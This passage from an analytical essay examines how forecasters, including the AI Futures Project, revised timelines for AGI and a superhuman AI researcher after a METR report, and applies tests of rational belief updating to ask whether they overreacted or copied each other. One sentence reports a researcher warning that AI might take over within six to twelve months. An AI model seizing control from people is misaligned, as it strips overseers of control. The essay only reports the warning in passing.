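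Anyone who changed their date because of the hidden evidence was therefore trusting METR's judgement. That seems reasonable, since METR doesn't sell AI models and its staff had not expected the result. Greenblatt, another outside expert, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Their surprise suggests they weren't just looking to confirm what they already believed. But if METR has misread the data, all the forecasters who trusted it will make the same mistake.

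### The revisions and the replies

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) made what he called a "strong update" to earlier dates because AI was already speeding up research more than he had realised and because it was improving faster. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, calling the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might take over within six to twelve months.

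Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks earlier (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz, 2026). He thought anyone making a large revision now was probably right to make it, but must have made a mistake before. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that many of the revisions felt like "people fixing their failure to update previously". He also worried that some people were now overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%.

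His criticism fairly applies to people who ignored Anthropic's estimate out of habit. But someone who thought Anthropic would claim fast progress whether or not it was happening had good reason to wait for METR. There was also contrary evidence from earlier in 2026, when the newsletter Second Thoughts noted that, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, AI's boost to researchers' work was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted for that point. And a large revision doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was a mistake, since events that a good forecaster gives a 4% chance should still happen one time in 25.

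Sceptics replied that the evidence was too thin to justify such large changes. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complained that the public had received METR's conclusion without the evidence. Lorica noted that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers and might not apply to messier work, although he thought the main finding was significant. Ege Erdil seems to have changed his forecast little, if at all, since his median date for full automation was still 2040 three weeks after the report.

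The AI Futures Project's new date is also based on overlapping evidence. The group tried several simple methods, which gave arrival dates for a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. But most used data about Anthropic, either from METR's report or from the company itself. If the data exaggerate AI's contribution, most of the methods will give a date that is too early, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

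### A test for rational revision

A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's review of their 2025 predictions asked whether they should be able to see big changes in their dates coming "a mile away". Good forecasters will change their estimates, but they shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. If a forecaster expects to give AGI by 2030 a higher chance next month than she does today, she already has reason to think today's figure is too low and should raise it now.

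This rule applies to the chance that something will happen by a fixed date. It doesn't apply directly to a median date, which a forecaster can honestly keep moving later as years pass without AGI.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin built a second test on the same idea in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement by adding up the squares of the changes in a forecaster's probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability. Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and falls to zero when she is certain either way. They showed that if she revises rationally, her movement will on average equal the fall in her uncertainty.

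Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance, and knows that a report due tomorrow is equally likely to move her to 20% or to 80%. Either way, her estimate moves by 0.3, which is 0.09 when squared. Her uncertainty, measured as the probability of AGI by 2030 times the probability of no AGI by then, also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. On average, squared movement will exceed the fall in uncertainty for someone who overreacts to news, because she keeps changing her mind without getting much closer to an answer, and will fall short of it for someone who clings to her first opinion.

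Now suppose her probabilities over two years are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, so her movement is 0.18. Her uncertainty is 0.24 at both the start (0.4 × 0.6) and the end (0.6 × 0.4), so it hasn't fallen.

One series of forecasts can't prove overreaction, because for a rational forecaster, movement in the forecasts and the fall in uncertainty need only be equal on average. A forecaster who drops from 0.4 to 0.1 and then climbs to 0.6 may look carried along by the mood when she has only received bad news followed by good news. A rational forecaster who starts at 0.4 can have up to a one in nine chance of making those moves. If most of fifty forecasts on unrelated questions did the same, overreaction would be a much better explanation.

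Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 seems to have followed a similar path. His median was 2027 in January 2025, so the chance must have been around half. It was lower a year later, when his median was December 2030, and by November 2026 his group's estimates were around half again. Ending up where he started could be a sign that he overreacts.

The order of his changes suggests the opposite. Between January 2025 and November 2026 he moved his dates later four times in a row and then earlier three times in a row. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of so few reversals would be only 11%. Long runs like these are typical of people who react too slowly and have to keep moving in the same direction. But the rule doesn't strictly cover changes in median dates, and these changes all concern one forecaster and one technology. Including everyone who moved with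 him wouldn't add much evidence, because they were all responding to the same events.

### Shared evidence or copying

Members of the AI Futures Project say that other people have influenced their forecasts. Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, and thinks this was at least partly because he had been spending time around people with earlier dates. In April 2026 the group gave a little weight to company researchers who kept predicting, in public and in private, that AI would soon automate AI research. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected an automated coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt there would be one by then.

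Deference has also made Kokotajlo's dates later. In August 2026 he thought that AI was making engineers about twice as fast and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the extra speed was doubling about every 3.6 months, but the AI Futures Project explains that he used five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the growth was slower. Going from two times to 20 times takes a little over four doublings of the extra speed, so in the group's simplest model, the longer doubling time moved the automated coder from about November 2027 to May 2028.

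In August, Lifland and colleagues used the same model to forecast when the automated coder would arrive, but working together did not make them agree. Their medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They also acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen numbers for the model that confirmed what they already believed. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had already seen the output of one simple version.

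The order of events can rule out some copying. On 9 November, Mowshowitz wrote that METR's report had already led many people to predict earlier dates. The AI Futures Project didn't publish its new forecast until the next day, so those people can't have been copying it, though they could have been copying METR's staff or each other.

If forecasters wrote down their forecasts before discussing them, it would be easier to tell whether they were responding to evidence or to one another. Suppose two friends each give AGI by 2028 a 20% chance, then read a report that should raise it to 50%. If both record 50% before they talk, the change came from the report. If one then hears the other's figure and goes up to 80%, she has counted the report twice, because her friend's figure was based on it too. If she had recorded only the 80%, she would seem to have found the report far more convincing than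 she did.

People who revise their AGI date because of new evidence should revise related forecasts too. If they learn that AI is speeding up research, for example, they should raise their forecasts of AI test scores for next year. After ChatGPT came out, the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys changed their general date much more than their dates for specific tasks, which looks more like a change of mood than a response to evidence.

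An experiment could measure both effects. Researchers could randomly assign some forecasters to read METR's report without seeing anyone's new dates, and others to see the new dates without the report. If the first group changed their dates about as much as the public forecasters did in November, the evidence would be enough to explain the change. If the second group changed theirs nearly as much, copying could explain it too. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, and it would be hard to run now because most people who follow the subject have already heard about both the report and the new dates.
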